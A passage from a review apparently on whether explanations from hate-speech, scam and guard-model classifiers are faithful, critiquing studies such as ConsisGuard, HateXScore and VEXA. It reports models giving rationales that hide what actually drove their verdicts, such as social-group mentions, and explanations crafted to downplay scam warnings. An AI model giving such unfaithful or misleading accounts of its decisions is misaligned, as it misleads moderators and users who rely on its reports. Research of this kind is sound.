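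Putting the verdict before the rationale and giving the verdict more weight in training raised the AUC to 87.2. The detector still produced explanations and kept most of its accuracy, but the rationale could no longer influence the verdict because it was generated afterwards.

### A verdict that ignores its rationale

*ConsisGuard* deals with guards whose verdict contradicts the rationale before it. In under-enforcement, the rationale describes a harm but the verdict is "safe", so harmful content gets through. In over-enforcement, the rationale describes the content as acceptable but the verdict is "unsafe". A moderator who sees such a contradiction at least knows that the rationale doesn't explain the verdict.

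The researchers measure the problem with an LLM judge that gives two scores out of 10. Policy grounding, S_pg, is high if the rationale applies the safety policy correctly to the content. Decision entailment, S_de, is high if the verdict follows from the rationale. They combine the two into a consistency score, where λ sets the weight of each:

S_pec = λS_pg + (1 − λ)S_de

Their remedy begins with better training examples. A teacher model receives the policy, the content and the correct label and writes a rationale, and the researchers keep only examples with a high consistency score. They then look for the attention heads, small components of the model, that matter most for writing the rationale and those that matter most for the verdict. The activity of each set gives a vector, v_R for the rationale and v_Y for the verdict. Further training keeps both close to reference values, marked with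 an asterisk, taken from highly consistent examples:

L = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The last term, with strength η, keeps the relation between the two vectors close to the relation in those examples. The concern is that a model could learn to write text that looks consistent while still reaching its verdict by a separate route.

Both kinds of contradiction became rarer after training on the filtered examples, and rarer still after the work on the attention heads. For a guard model with 7 billion parameters, the average F1 score rose from 69.94 to 81.58 on users' prompts and from 68.05 to 81.65 on models' responses. Most of that improvement came from the training examples, since the guard model still scored 81.10 on prompts and 80.78 on responses without the work on the attention heads.

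The evidence on consistency is weaker. The work on the attention heads raised the consistency score on prompts from 9.11 to 9.39. This gain of 0.28 may be noise, since the untrained model's score differed by 0.37 between two of the paper's comparisons (8.02 and 8.39). DPO, a standard method that trains a model to prefer better outputs, scored higher on consistency than ConsisGuard in the same comparison (9.65 against 9.36 on prompts), though its F1 score was about a point lower. The researchers argue that such methods mainly improve consistency on the surface, which may be true, but their consistency score can't show it.

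Under its instructions for decision entailment, the judge also deducts points for overlooking irony or context, so the score partly measures the quality of the reasoning. Because the main results report only the combined score, a higher score could mean that the guard understood the policy better, that its verdicts followed from its rationales more often, or both.

Even perfect consistency would not prove that the rationale led to the verdict. The judge would give full marks to a guard that decides first and then writes a good justification, and ConsisGuard learns from a teacher that does this. Consistency is still worth having, because a contradiction reveals an unfaithful rationale without access to the model. Occasional contradictions also fit Na's account. If a guard settles its verdict separately from its rationale, the two will usually agree, because training rewards agreement, but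 they will sometimes conflict.

### Stated and actual influences

A platform can also compare the reasons a model gives with the factors that change its answers. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the other applicant, now the woman, in 70 percent. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

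To measure this systematically, Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the concepts in a question and to write versions of it with one concept removed or changed. They collected 50 responses to each version from the model under test. For every concept C in a question x, they calculated two numbers:

CE(x, C) = average of D_KL(answers to the changed question ‖ answers to x)

EE(x, C) = share of explanations that present C as an influence

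The causal effect (CE) is calculated using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. EE is the effect that the explanations imply. An explanation is faithful to the extent that CE and EE correlate across the concepts in a question. A correlation of 1 means perfect faithfulness, and a negative correlation means that the explanations tend to emphasize the concepts that matter least.

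One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked who was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined. Its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had a causal effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o frequently chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training had made the model cautious about social groups, but it attributed its caution to the question's ambiguity. The faithfulness score was −0.34.

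This resembles explanation A in the invented hate speech case. The mention of a group changes the model's answer, but the explanation gives a respectable reason that leaves the group out. The hidden influence here is a precaution rather than a prejudice, but that makes little difference to the reader.

Over 30 questions about social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. There are too few questions to rank the models, and all three models are now old. The patterns are more informative than the averages, because a developer who knows that explanations omit social groups can test for that omission.

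Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, directly compared explanations from language models and attribution methods on comment moderation. They used 7,000 Instagram comments, half of them offensive. SHAP and LIME explained two traditional classifiers, a random forest and XGBoost, both of which combine many decision trees. Llama 3 and Gemma 3 classified the comments themselves and then, in a separate prompt containing the label, listed the words that justified it. In an erasure test, the researchers deleted the chosen words and measured how far the F1 score fell.

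| Classifier | Who or what chose the words | Average words deleted | Fall in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SHAP | 11.9 | 39 |
| Random forest | Random choice | 4.2 | 19 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 4.2 | 37 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 4.2 | 28 |
| XGBoost | Random choice | 4.2 | 18 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 | Gemma 3 | 3.9 | 22 |

Carvalho and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME are more faithful than the language models. Deleting the words the language models chose causes only slightly larger falls than deleting random words. The XGBoost rows support SHAP and LIME, because deleting the words they chose causes much larger falls than deleting the same number of random words. The random forest result for SHAP is weaker evidence, because the comments average 12 to 15 words and deleting 11.9 leaves very little to classify. The researchers also counted comments with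 too few remaining words as not offensive.

These numbers don't support the verdict on the language models. Llama 3 and Gemma 3 were explaining their own labels, not those of XGBoost, and they named fewer words. Deleting the words Llama 3 named lowered its F1 score by about 8.5 points per word, compared with 8.8 for SHAP and XGBoost. This average is crude because words don't contribute equally, but it removes most of the apparent gap. A fair comparison would test the same language model throughout and delete the same number of words each time, whether chosen by SHAP, at random or by the model itself.

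### Explanations that help to predict

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is more optimistic. Mayne, Kang and colleagues asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make two-way decisions about described cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. Five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

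gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. All 18 models had a positive gain, ranging from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every question would have gained only 77.8 percent, while predictors given its explanations gained 35.6 percent.

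A sensible explanation might help whether or not it describes anything about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another company or family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that other models' explanations lack, contrary to the strongest doubts about introspection. But the other models' explanations delivered 88 to 95 percent of the gain from the models' own, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasons that different models share.

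The tests also cover mostly medical and business data, not moderation. The closest task was a set of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, where the average gain was only 6.0 percent. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. A moderator who believed such an explanation would wrongly predict the model's decisions in cases where a social group influenced them without being mentioned.

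### What would settle the question

These results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they concern different claims. Suppose a guard labels the invented post "hateful" solely because of the nationality, then generates a rationale saying that the post calls for a group's exclusion. Resampling the rationale would not change the verdict, and an LLM judge would find the rationale fully consistent. The rationale would also help people predict the guard's verdicts on many other hateful posts. But it would fail Matton and colleagues' test, and it would mislead anyone trying to predict the verdict on a friendly post about the same nationality.

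Researchers disagree about how much a model can report about itself. The addition example and the planted influences show that a model's account can be wrong even when it sounds natural, while Mayne and colleagues show that it contains some private information on average. Both can be true, but an average doesn't establish that the one explanation a user's appeal depends on is accurate.

Answering this question requires an experiment on a current guard model with a written policy. gpt-oss-safeguard would be a good candidate because researchers can download it and change its reasoning. They would first record the verdict it gives when made to answer without reasoning. They would then let it reason, edit the reasoning at the point that matters under the policy, and compare the effect with that of a harmless rewording. Finally, they would change the post itself and let the guard reason without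 edits. One version would alter the feature that the rationale names, and another would alter a feature it omits, such as nationality.

The sample would have to include easy and difficult posts, and both correct and wrong verdicts. The researchers would repeat each run to measure how often the verdict changes by chance. If editing the reasoning changed the verdict, and the features named in the rationale affected the verdict more than the omitted ones, a platform could reasonably present the rationale as a report of the decision. If the final verdict nearly always matched the guard's immediate answer, or the omitted features had more effect, the platform could use the rationale only as an argument for a moderator to check.

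## Do the tests of faithfulness measure faithfulness?

Explanation B did much better than explanation A on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both scores rely on the assumption that a classifier's response to a post with missing words shows how it handled the whole post. That assumption often fails, and newer measures that combine several tests have their own problems.

### What deleting words does to a text

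A classifier is trained on whole posts, but deleting ten scattered words from a forty-word post usually leaves a fragment that nobody would write. If the score falls, the deleted words may have been the basis for the label, or the classifier may be reacting to the broken text. Some researchers instead replace words with a neutral "mask" symbol, and others weaken the numbers that represent each word inside the model. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) warns that different treatments of missing words lead to different scores. For explanation B, an engineer could replace the nationality with an ordinary word such as "visitors". If the score still fell to about 0.22, broken grammar would not be the cause.

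Words also act together. Suppose one post contains two slurs, either of which is enough for a high hate score. Another contains a group's name and a demand to leave, which the classifier finds hateful only in combination. In each case, an explanation names just the first element (the figures are invented):

| | Two slurs | Group's name and demand |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the full post | 0.90 | 0.90 |
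| Score without the first element | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Score of the first element alone | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Both explanations name something the classifier used, but the first scores very well on sufficiency and very badly on comprehensiveness, and the second does the reverse. An evaluator who used only one of the measures would reject a true explanation.

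Papers use the name "comprehensiveness" for more than one quantity. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the original measure tracks only the score of the label the model first chose. With HateXplain's three labels, a fall in the "hateful" score counts the same whether the confidence moves to "offensive" or to "normal". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* instead counts how often the label changes. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a change, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 does not.

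*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that comprehensiveness naturally rises as a test removes more of the text. Long explanations therefore have an advantage over short ones. The thesis on varied explanations addresses this by deleting the same number of words for every method.

In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested four explanation methods on posts that mix Hindi and English, each with a classifier trained to use that method. When they deleted a fixed number of top-ranked words, Gradient×Input caused the largest fall in confidence (0.68, against 0.41 for Integrated Gradients). When they deleted every word above a cut-off weight, Integrated Gradients caused the largest fall (0.82, against 0.54 for Gradient×Input). Which method appeared most faithful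 therefore depended on how the test selected words to delete, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

Erasure tests still have some value despite these defects. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency because a 2022 comparison of six measures by Chan and colleagues found that these two gave higher scores to more faithful explanations and took little computation. But that comparison mainly checked whether a measure scored the output of an established method above a random explanation. Explanation A names a phrase that a sensible person would choose, and a measure that reliably gives random explanations low scores may not do the same for plausible but false ones.

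### Attribution methods that disagree

Erasure tests would be most useful for deciding between attribution methods that give different results, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do on Dhara and Sheth's toxicity classifier. They describe SHAP's narrow focus and the wider spread of Integrated Gradients as a trade-off between clarity and context.

Their evidence is more limited than that description suggests. The printed examples apply SHAP to two comments, one calling someone a moron and a sarcastic one about Hillary Clinton that the classifier wrongly flagged. They apply Integrated Gradients to a third comment, which the classifier correctly labelled harmless with a probability of 0.997. The highest-weighted words in that comment included "away", "war" and "to". A harmless comment may have no obvious words to highlight, so the comment, rather than the method, could explain the more diffuse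 result. A proper comparison would run both methods on the same comments and measure how far they agree.

Qureshi and colleagues did calculate agreement, using Kendall's τ. This compares two rankings of the same words, pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Attention and Gradient×Input agreed most, at about 0.45, which means they ordered roughly 72 percent of word pairs the same way. LIME's agreement with the other methods was near zero or negative. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to LIME scoring whole words while the others score fragments of words. That may be part of the reason, but LIME also estimates a word's weight by removing words, while the others calculate it from the model's internal values.

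Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. One could correctly identify the words whose removal would change the score, and another the words to which the score is most sensitive. But a moderator sees only a highlight, and will take it to mean that those words were the reason for the decision. Two different highlights can't both be right in that sense, and an erasure test is a biased way to choose between them because it favours methods that work by erasure.

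### What a correlation of −0.52 means

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at whether the measures agree with one another. They trained BERT-based classifiers on HateXplain and on 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments, giving them the annotators' highlights in several forms. One form kept only the words that most annotators had marked. Another weighted each word by how many annotators had marked it, to preserve their disagreement. The classifiers' attention weights served as the explanations.

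Each faithfulness measure came in two versions. The hard version removed or kept whole words. The soft version scaled the numbers that represent each word, so a word with a weight of 0.7 was mostly removed in one test and mostly kept in the other.

The correlation between hard comprehensiveness and hard sufficiency was −0.52 on HateXplain and −0.74 in Portuguese. Higher is better for comprehensiveness and lower is better for sufficiency, so a negative correlation means that models that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other. This is mild evidence that the measures agree, although Muscato and colleagues interpret the negative sign as a trade-off between them.

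This evidence is very mild, because the English figure comes from only ten model configurations. One of them had both the lowest comprehensiveness (0.260) and the worst sufficiency (0.293). Without it, the sign reverses, and the published scores of the other nine correlate at about +0.19.

The two versions of sufficiency disagree more seriously. Lower scores are better in both, so they should correlate positively, but on HateXplain the correlation was −0.46. With only ten configurations, the correlation is again uncertain, but one reversal is clear. The configuration with the worst hard sufficiency had the best soft sufficiency (0.092), so its explanations can look like the best or the worst of the group depending on how the test removes words.

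Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate the faithfulness of explanations for 40 posts from 1 to 5. The participants saw each post, its label and the highlighted words, and judged whether the highlights reflected what had probably influenced the model. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out this kind of evidence. Four of the five gave the highlights a 5 for one post that used a slur for Muslims. The researchers could have checked that judgement by deleting the words and running the model again. The participants often disagreed with one another, which the researchers attributed to the subjectivity of the task, though guessing could equally explain it.

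### HateXScore

The measures so far need a list of words, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that they are not suitable for explanations in ordinary language. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, try to adapt them. Their score for a written explanation of a hate speech decision is the average of four parts:

HateXScore = (HTC + QF + TGI + CC) / 4

- HTC, the hate-type check, is 1 if the explanation states a conclusion, such as "the text is hateful".
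- QF, quotation faithfulness, is the change in the model's hate score after a program masks the words that the explanation quotes. For a verdict of "not hateful", it is 1 minus that change. It is 0 if the explanation quotes nothing or the whole post.
- TGI, target-group identification, is 1 if the explanation names a protected group from a chosen list and, for a hateful post, connects it to the hateful content.
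- CC, the consistency check, is 1 for a hateful verdict if QF is at least a threshold τ and TGI is 1. Hu and Lee set τ at 0.3.

Only QF tests the model. The other parts test whether the explanation is complete and coherent. This is useful, but the explanation would score the same on those parts if the model had labelled the post at random.

Hu and Lee applied the score to seven language models on nearly 16,000 texts from six datasets, four in English, one in Chinese and one in Korean. GPT-4o had the highest average score on all six. Models with similar accuracy sometimes had different scores. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, Mistral-7B and Gemma-27B both labelled about 85 percent of texts correctly, but Mistral's HateXScore was 0.551 and Gemma's was 0.727. Mistral's average QF was 0.156, which means its quotations had hardly any effect on its verdicts.

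For the invented post, assume that explanations A and B both call it hateful and connect the nationality to the hatred, and that masking the words they quote has the same effect as deleting them did earlier. A's result then depends on how A refers to the group:

| Explanation | HTC | QF | TGI | CC | HateXScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, naming the group by a word that is not in the post | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 0 | 0.515 |
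| A, repeating the post's word for the group | 1 | At least 0.69 | 1 | 1 | At least 0.92 |
| B | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |

In the first row, the measure correctly ranks B well above A. The second row shows how easily it can fail. The program treats words that appear in both the explanation and the post as quotations, whether or not they are part of the stated reason. If A mentions the nationality in passing, the program masks that word along with the phrase. A then does at least as well as B, as long as masking the phrase too doesn't push the score back up, even though A still gives the phrase as its reason.

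The average can also hide an explanation's faults. Any explanation of a hateful verdict that states its conclusion and names the group gets at least 0.5, even if its quotation had no effect on the verdict. When the group is named, raising QF from 0.29 to 0.30 raises the average from 0.57 to 0.83, because the consistency check repeats information from two of the other parts. Different faults can also produce the same average. In one of Hu and Lee's tests, an explanation that quoted an invented phrase scored 0.5, as did one that quoted a real slur but left out the group it targets. They report the four parts next to the average, and a platform should read the parts first.

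The printed rules also conflict when the verdict is that a text is harmless. A good explanation of such a verdict has a QF near 1, but the consistency check requires a QF below 0.3 and an explanation that names no group. The published results suggest that the software follows different rules. Judging by its accuracy and F1 score, GPT-4o labelled about 98 percent of one English dataset "not hateful" when its prompt included two sample answers. It still averaged 0.885 for QF, 0.851 for naming a group and 0.996 for consistency, which would be impossible under the printed rules.

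To validate the score, Hu and Lee gave 600 explanations by GPT-4o, half of them for hateful verdicts, to three annotators with moderation experience. The annotators judged whether each explanation quoted text that influenced the prediction and whether it named the right group. Agreement among the three annotators (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.758 for quotations and 0.731 for groups. When Hu and Lee added their measure as a fourth rater, agreement was 0.783 and 0.746.

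The result for groups is convincing, because anyone can check whether a post attacks a named group. The result for quotations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the annotators, like the participants in Muscato and colleagues' study, could judge only whether the quoted words ought to have mattered. The measure agreed with the annotators slightly better than they agreed with one another, which would be a good result for a measure of plausibility. But a measure of faithfulness is most useful when the real cause is one that people would not suspect, and in those cases it ought to disagree with them.

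Hu and Lee also found that the score could help a platform find wrong labels. When GPT-4o's verdict differed from the dataset's label, the annotators sided with the model 74.8 percent of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, but only 22.7 percent of the time otherwise. However, the annotators read the explanation before giving their own verdict, so a well-constructed explanation may have persuaded them.

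### An ideal reasoner as the standard

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, judge an explanation by how closely it resembles the one a rational person would give under ideal conditions, instead of comparing it with the model's computation. This adds a third meaning of "faithful", alongside true to the model and true to a source. They argue that tests based on changing the input don't suit free-form explanations, partly because toxicity often can't be traced to particular words.

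One standard for explaining toxicity verdicts comes from informal logic, the study of everyday argument. The reasons should be relevant, should not repeat one another, and together should leave out nothing important in the text or in general knowledge. Each reason for a "toxic" verdict should be enough on its own, while every reason for a "not toxic" verdict should be necessary, because one remaining sign of harm would change the verdict.

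The test has three stages. A model first gives a verdict with reasons. In separate prompts, it then receives its own reasons and has to say whether they are enough, and finally it faces the same question about individual reasons. Six metrics combine what the model answers with how confident it was, calculated from the probabilities of the words it produced, and with how similar the reasons are in meaning. The metric for the strength of the original reasons, for example, is the average over all reasons of:

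0.8 × confidence in the reason + 0.2 × similarity to the post

Mothilal and colleagues tested four open models on 1,024 texts from each of five datasets. In at least 89 percent of cases, the largest model, Llama-70B, confirmed that its original reasons were enough, while Ministral-8B almost never did. Llama-8B often answered that no more reasons were needed and then gave more. All four did poorly on questions about a single reason, and the smaller models sometimes repeated their verdict instead of answering.

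Finding these contradictions is useful because a model that abandons its reasons when asked about them again gives its reader little to rely on. But a system could defend explanation A every time and still flag posts because of the nationality, so consistency under questioning does not establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. The standard for individual reasons is also doubtful. "It names a national group" and "it demands that they leave" together justify calling a post hateful, but neither is enough alone, and a model that correctly recognised this would score lower. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their metrics measure what they are meant to, so until someone does, a high score is best read as a sign of orderly argument.

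### Training on human rationales

Several research groups train classifiers on annotators' highlights to try to improve the classifiers' explanations. This training might make a classifier rely on the words people consider important, or the classifier might only learn to highlight those words, which would conceal the basis for its decisions, as with the selector in Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example.

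Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, added a penalty to BERT's training:

L = L_label + α × average of (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here L_label is the ordinary training error, aᵢ is the attention that the model gives to word i, and rᵢ is 1 if most annotators marked that word and 0 if they didn't. The attention comes from a single attention head, one of 144 in this version of BERT. With α at 10, the results on HateXplain compare with the published scores for ordinary BERT as follows:

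| | Ordinary BERT | Trained on highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with annotators (higher is better) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

The new explanations match the annotators far better, but comprehensiveness got slightly worse and sufficiency slightly better. Eilertsen and colleagues call the new explanations more faithful, but these figures don't clearly support that. The negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident about the highlighted words alone than about the whole post. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that the model is "less distracted by the context". But a bare list of insults may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's confidence in it means little.

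Their other results make the worrying interpretation more plausible. As they raised α from 0 to 100, the highlights' overlap with the annotators' rose from 0.019 to 0.572, but the F1 score hardly changed. One would expect this if the supervised head had little influence on the verdict, but it isn't proof, since a model can reach equally good verdicts in different ways. On the Portuguese comments, comprehensiveness was 0.454, compared with 0.909 when LIME explained a model built on the same Portuguese version of BERT. The words the annotators marked were apparently not the ones that mattered most to the classifier, although the two models were trained differently.

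The best evidence for the other side comes from *X-MuTeST*, in which Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on hate speech in Telugu, Hindi and English, with and without human highlights. They explained each model with two methods, which gives twelve comparisons in which only the training differs. Training with highlights improved both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all twelve, and raised comprehensiveness by 0.07 on average. In Hindi, the explanations barely moved closer to the annotators' highlights, so a closer match alone can't explain the gains there.

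The result is impressively consistent, but it has more than one possible explanation. The trained models may rely on fewer words, which would mean that five words capture more of the decision and that the models have become easier to explain. Or the models may just be more confident, which leaves more room for the score to fall. The Telugu figures are particularly hard to interpret because the test masks the top five words or word fragments, and the average Telugu text has only 6.5 words.

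The formula printed for one of the two explanation methods also weights words the wrong way round. Rehman and colleagues run the classifier on single words and short phrases, and the formula gives each one more weight the further its score is from the full text's. In the invented case, the nationality alone scores 0.88, close to the full post's 0.91, so it would get almost no weight, while the phrase about going back, at 0.40, would get much more. The software may work differently from the printed formula. The six comparisons that use LIME don't have this problem.

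Their final system then adds words chosen by Llama-3.1, a model that plays no part in the classifier's decision. These words may well bring the explanation closer to what annotators would mark, but they add no information about the classifier. The longer list would still tend to score higher on a test that deleted the listed words.

In the newest of the three studies, Qureshi and colleagues conclude that training on human rationales improves both plausibility and faithfulness, but they give no explanation scores for classifiers trained without them, so the study can't settle the question. Among the classifiers trained on rationales, the explanation method that best matched the annotators was not the one that produced the largest fall in confidence. On HateXplain, attention matched the annotators best, but deleting its top words lowered confidence by 0.64, compared with 0.72 for Integrated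 Gradients, which matched them less well.

The studies show that training reliably makes explanations look more like those of annotators, but its effect on faithfulness is uncertain. To separate the two effects, researchers could delete the same annotator-marked words for every model and compare how far the scores fall with and without the training. This test would not require an explanation method. A larger fall after training would show that the classifier itself had come to depend on the human reasons.

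### What a convincing validation would need

Researchers need to test a measure of faithfulness on decisions whose causes they already know. They could create such decisions by planting a shortcut in the training data, for example by adding a rare but harmless word to many of the hateful posts. They would confirm that adding the word to new posts raises the detector's score and that replacing it lowers the score. For each decision, they would write one explanation that names the planted word and another that quotes an offensive phrase, as a person explaining the decision would. A sound measure would rate the first explanation as more faithful.

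The measure would also have to prefer the second explanation for a twin classifier that never saw the planted word and does respond to the phrase. Because the posts and explanations would stay the same, a measure that only rewarded unusual or convincing words would fail on one of the classifiers. The two explanations should be equally long, and their ranking should stay the same if researchers mask words or replace them with ordinary ones instead of deleting them. For written explanations, the researchers would also vary the wording and include versions that, like the second A above, mention the true cause without giving it as the reason.

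Planted shortcuts are cruder than most of what a real classifier learns, so a measure that passes a test with them would still need a trial on ordinary decisions. In that trial, researchers could use forward simulation, in which people predict the classifier's verdict on edited versions of a post, and report the results for wrong verdicts separately.

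## Can a grounded and readable explanation still mislead?

An explanation can name exactly the words that drove a classifier's score, pass every erasure test and still misinterpret those words. Take an invented text message: "Your bank account has been suspended. Verify your details within 24 hours." A scam detector gives it a high score, mostly because of "suspended", "verify" and "24 hours". Two explanations cite all three:

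> The message claims that your account is "suspended", asks you to "verify" your details and gives you only "24 hours". Scammers often set a deadline so that people act before they check with their bank.

> The words "suspended", "verify" and "24 hours" are common in security notices. Banks often ask customers to confirm their details quickly, so this is probably a routine account check.

Both are easy to read, and every quotation is accurate. The second could reassure someone who is about to give a thief their password.

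An and colleagues used VEXA, their pipeline for explaining scam scores, to study explanations like the second one. They hold the detector and the words extracted from it constant, while the language model writes an explanation that either keeps the detector's warning or plays down the risk. They separately control whether the language model receives these words, so they can compare explanations that cite the same evidence but interpret it differently. They call it a "grounding illusion" when an explanation still looks well supported but its interpretation weakens the warning.

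### Ratings of weakened warnings

Two language models and 28 people rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on five qualities. An and colleagues measure the illusion by comparing one of these, how well grounded the explanation seems, with three others:

gap = perceived grounding − (helpfulness + appropriateness + reasoning support) / 3

These are the average scores for explanations that cited the detector's evidence:

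| Rater | Warning | Clarity | Perceived grounding | Helpfulness | Appropriateness | Reasoning support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Kept | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | Weakened | 4.11 | 3.44 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 2.33 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kept | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weakened | 2.25 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
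| People | Kept | 4.27 | 3.89 | 4.27 | 4.14 | 3.92 | −0.22 |
| People | Weakened | 3.50 | 3.66 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 3.14 | 0.54 |

GPT-5.4 gave every weakened explanation the lowest possible score for helpfulness but rated them clear and moderately well grounded. A platform that checked only clarity and apparent grounding might therefore approve such an unhelpful warning.

When An and colleagues compared each participant's average ratings, weakening the warning significantly lowered helpfulness (by 1.41 points) and appropriateness (by 1.08). Perceived grounding fell by 0.39, which was not significant, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.94 to a rise of 0.16, so it may have fallen considerably too. A significant fall in one score and a non-significant fall in another also don't prove that the two falls differ. The most direct support for the illusion is that people rated the weakened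 explanations 0.50 points higher for grounding than for reasoning support, a significant difference. The two scores were almost equal when the explanation kept the warning.

The gap was much smaller for people than for GPT-5.4, but that doesn't show people were harder to mislead, because someone completely misled would give a weakened explanation 5 for everything, leaving no gap. This probably happened once with Gemini. The average and spread of its helpfulness scores are possible only if it gave seven explanations a 1 and one a 5, and the figures for appropriateness and reasoning support are the same. Unless that one explanation failed to weaken the warning, it misled Gemini more than any of the others, yet it can only have reduced the average gap. People's gap was small partly because they gave the weakened explanations middling scores for helpfulness. They may have been cautious about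 using the ends of the scale, or some of them may not have noticed the problem.

Perceived grounding is also a poor measure of actual grounding. The raters never saw the detector's evidence, so they could judge only whether an explanation seemed to fit the message. GPT-5.4 rated weakened explanations 4.89 for grounding when they were written without that evidence and 3.44 when they were written with it. When explanations kept the warning, human raters scored them nearly the same whether they were written without the evidence (3.96) or with it (3.89).

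"Illusion" is a slightly unfair word for some of these ratings. The weakened explanation of the bank message quotes the message correctly, and a rater who gives it credit for that has made no mistake. But groundedness should cover every claim, and nothing in the text supports the explanation's conclusion that the message is a routine check.

Each language model rated at most nine explanations of each kind, and An and colleagues deliberately constructed the weakened ones, so the study can't show how often a deployed system would produce one. It also measured opinions of explanations, not whether anyone fell for a scam. In a separate preregistered experiment on misinformation, deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025, *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*).

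*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a study of AI-supported fact-checking. Explanations that extracted relevant evidence and described how it supported the verdict did not increase people's reliance on wrong advice compared with no explanation. Evidence may make flawed reasoning easier to spot. But the paper also warns that evidence chosen selectively or taken out of context could be highly persuasive, and the second explanation of the bank message uses evidence this way.

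### Fluent explanations of wrong flags

In VEXA the explanation departs from the detector's verdict, but an explanation can also mislead by defending a verdict that is wrong. The explanations of wrong flags in *Explain the Flag*, weaker in content but still fluent, are an example. Its system looks for known slurs, separately asks a language model whether the text attacks a group, and merges the two explanations if both methods flag the text. Eighteen people from organisations concerned with hate speech and online safety rated the results from 1 to 5. Precision is the share of the system's flags that were correct:

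| Model and language | Precision | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, English | 0.92 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Claude, French | 0.96 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Claude, Greek | 0.75 | 3.35 | 4.12 |
| Llama-based, English | 0.82 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| Llama-based, French | 0.92 | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Llama-based, Greek | 0.82 | 3.19 | 4.04 |

*Explain the Flag* attributes the low content scores in Greek partly to the larger number of wrong flags. That fits the results for Claude but not for the Llama-based models, which were equally precise in English and Greek yet scored 0.73 points lower for content in Greek. The study doesn't give separate averages for right and wrong flags, so it is unclear how much worse the explanations of wrong flags were.

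When raters gave an English explanation a low score, their most common complaint was irrelevant information, which made up 53 percent of the complaints about Claude and 69 percent of those about the Llama-based model. They reported no incorrect details in English or French, and in Greek these complaints were under 2 percent. Explanations of wrong flags tended to contain extra details that justified the decision, and some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. Unlike the weakened scam warnings, these explanations overstate the problem, but in both cases the details can be accurate while the conclusion is wrong.

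### Coherent but unhelpful

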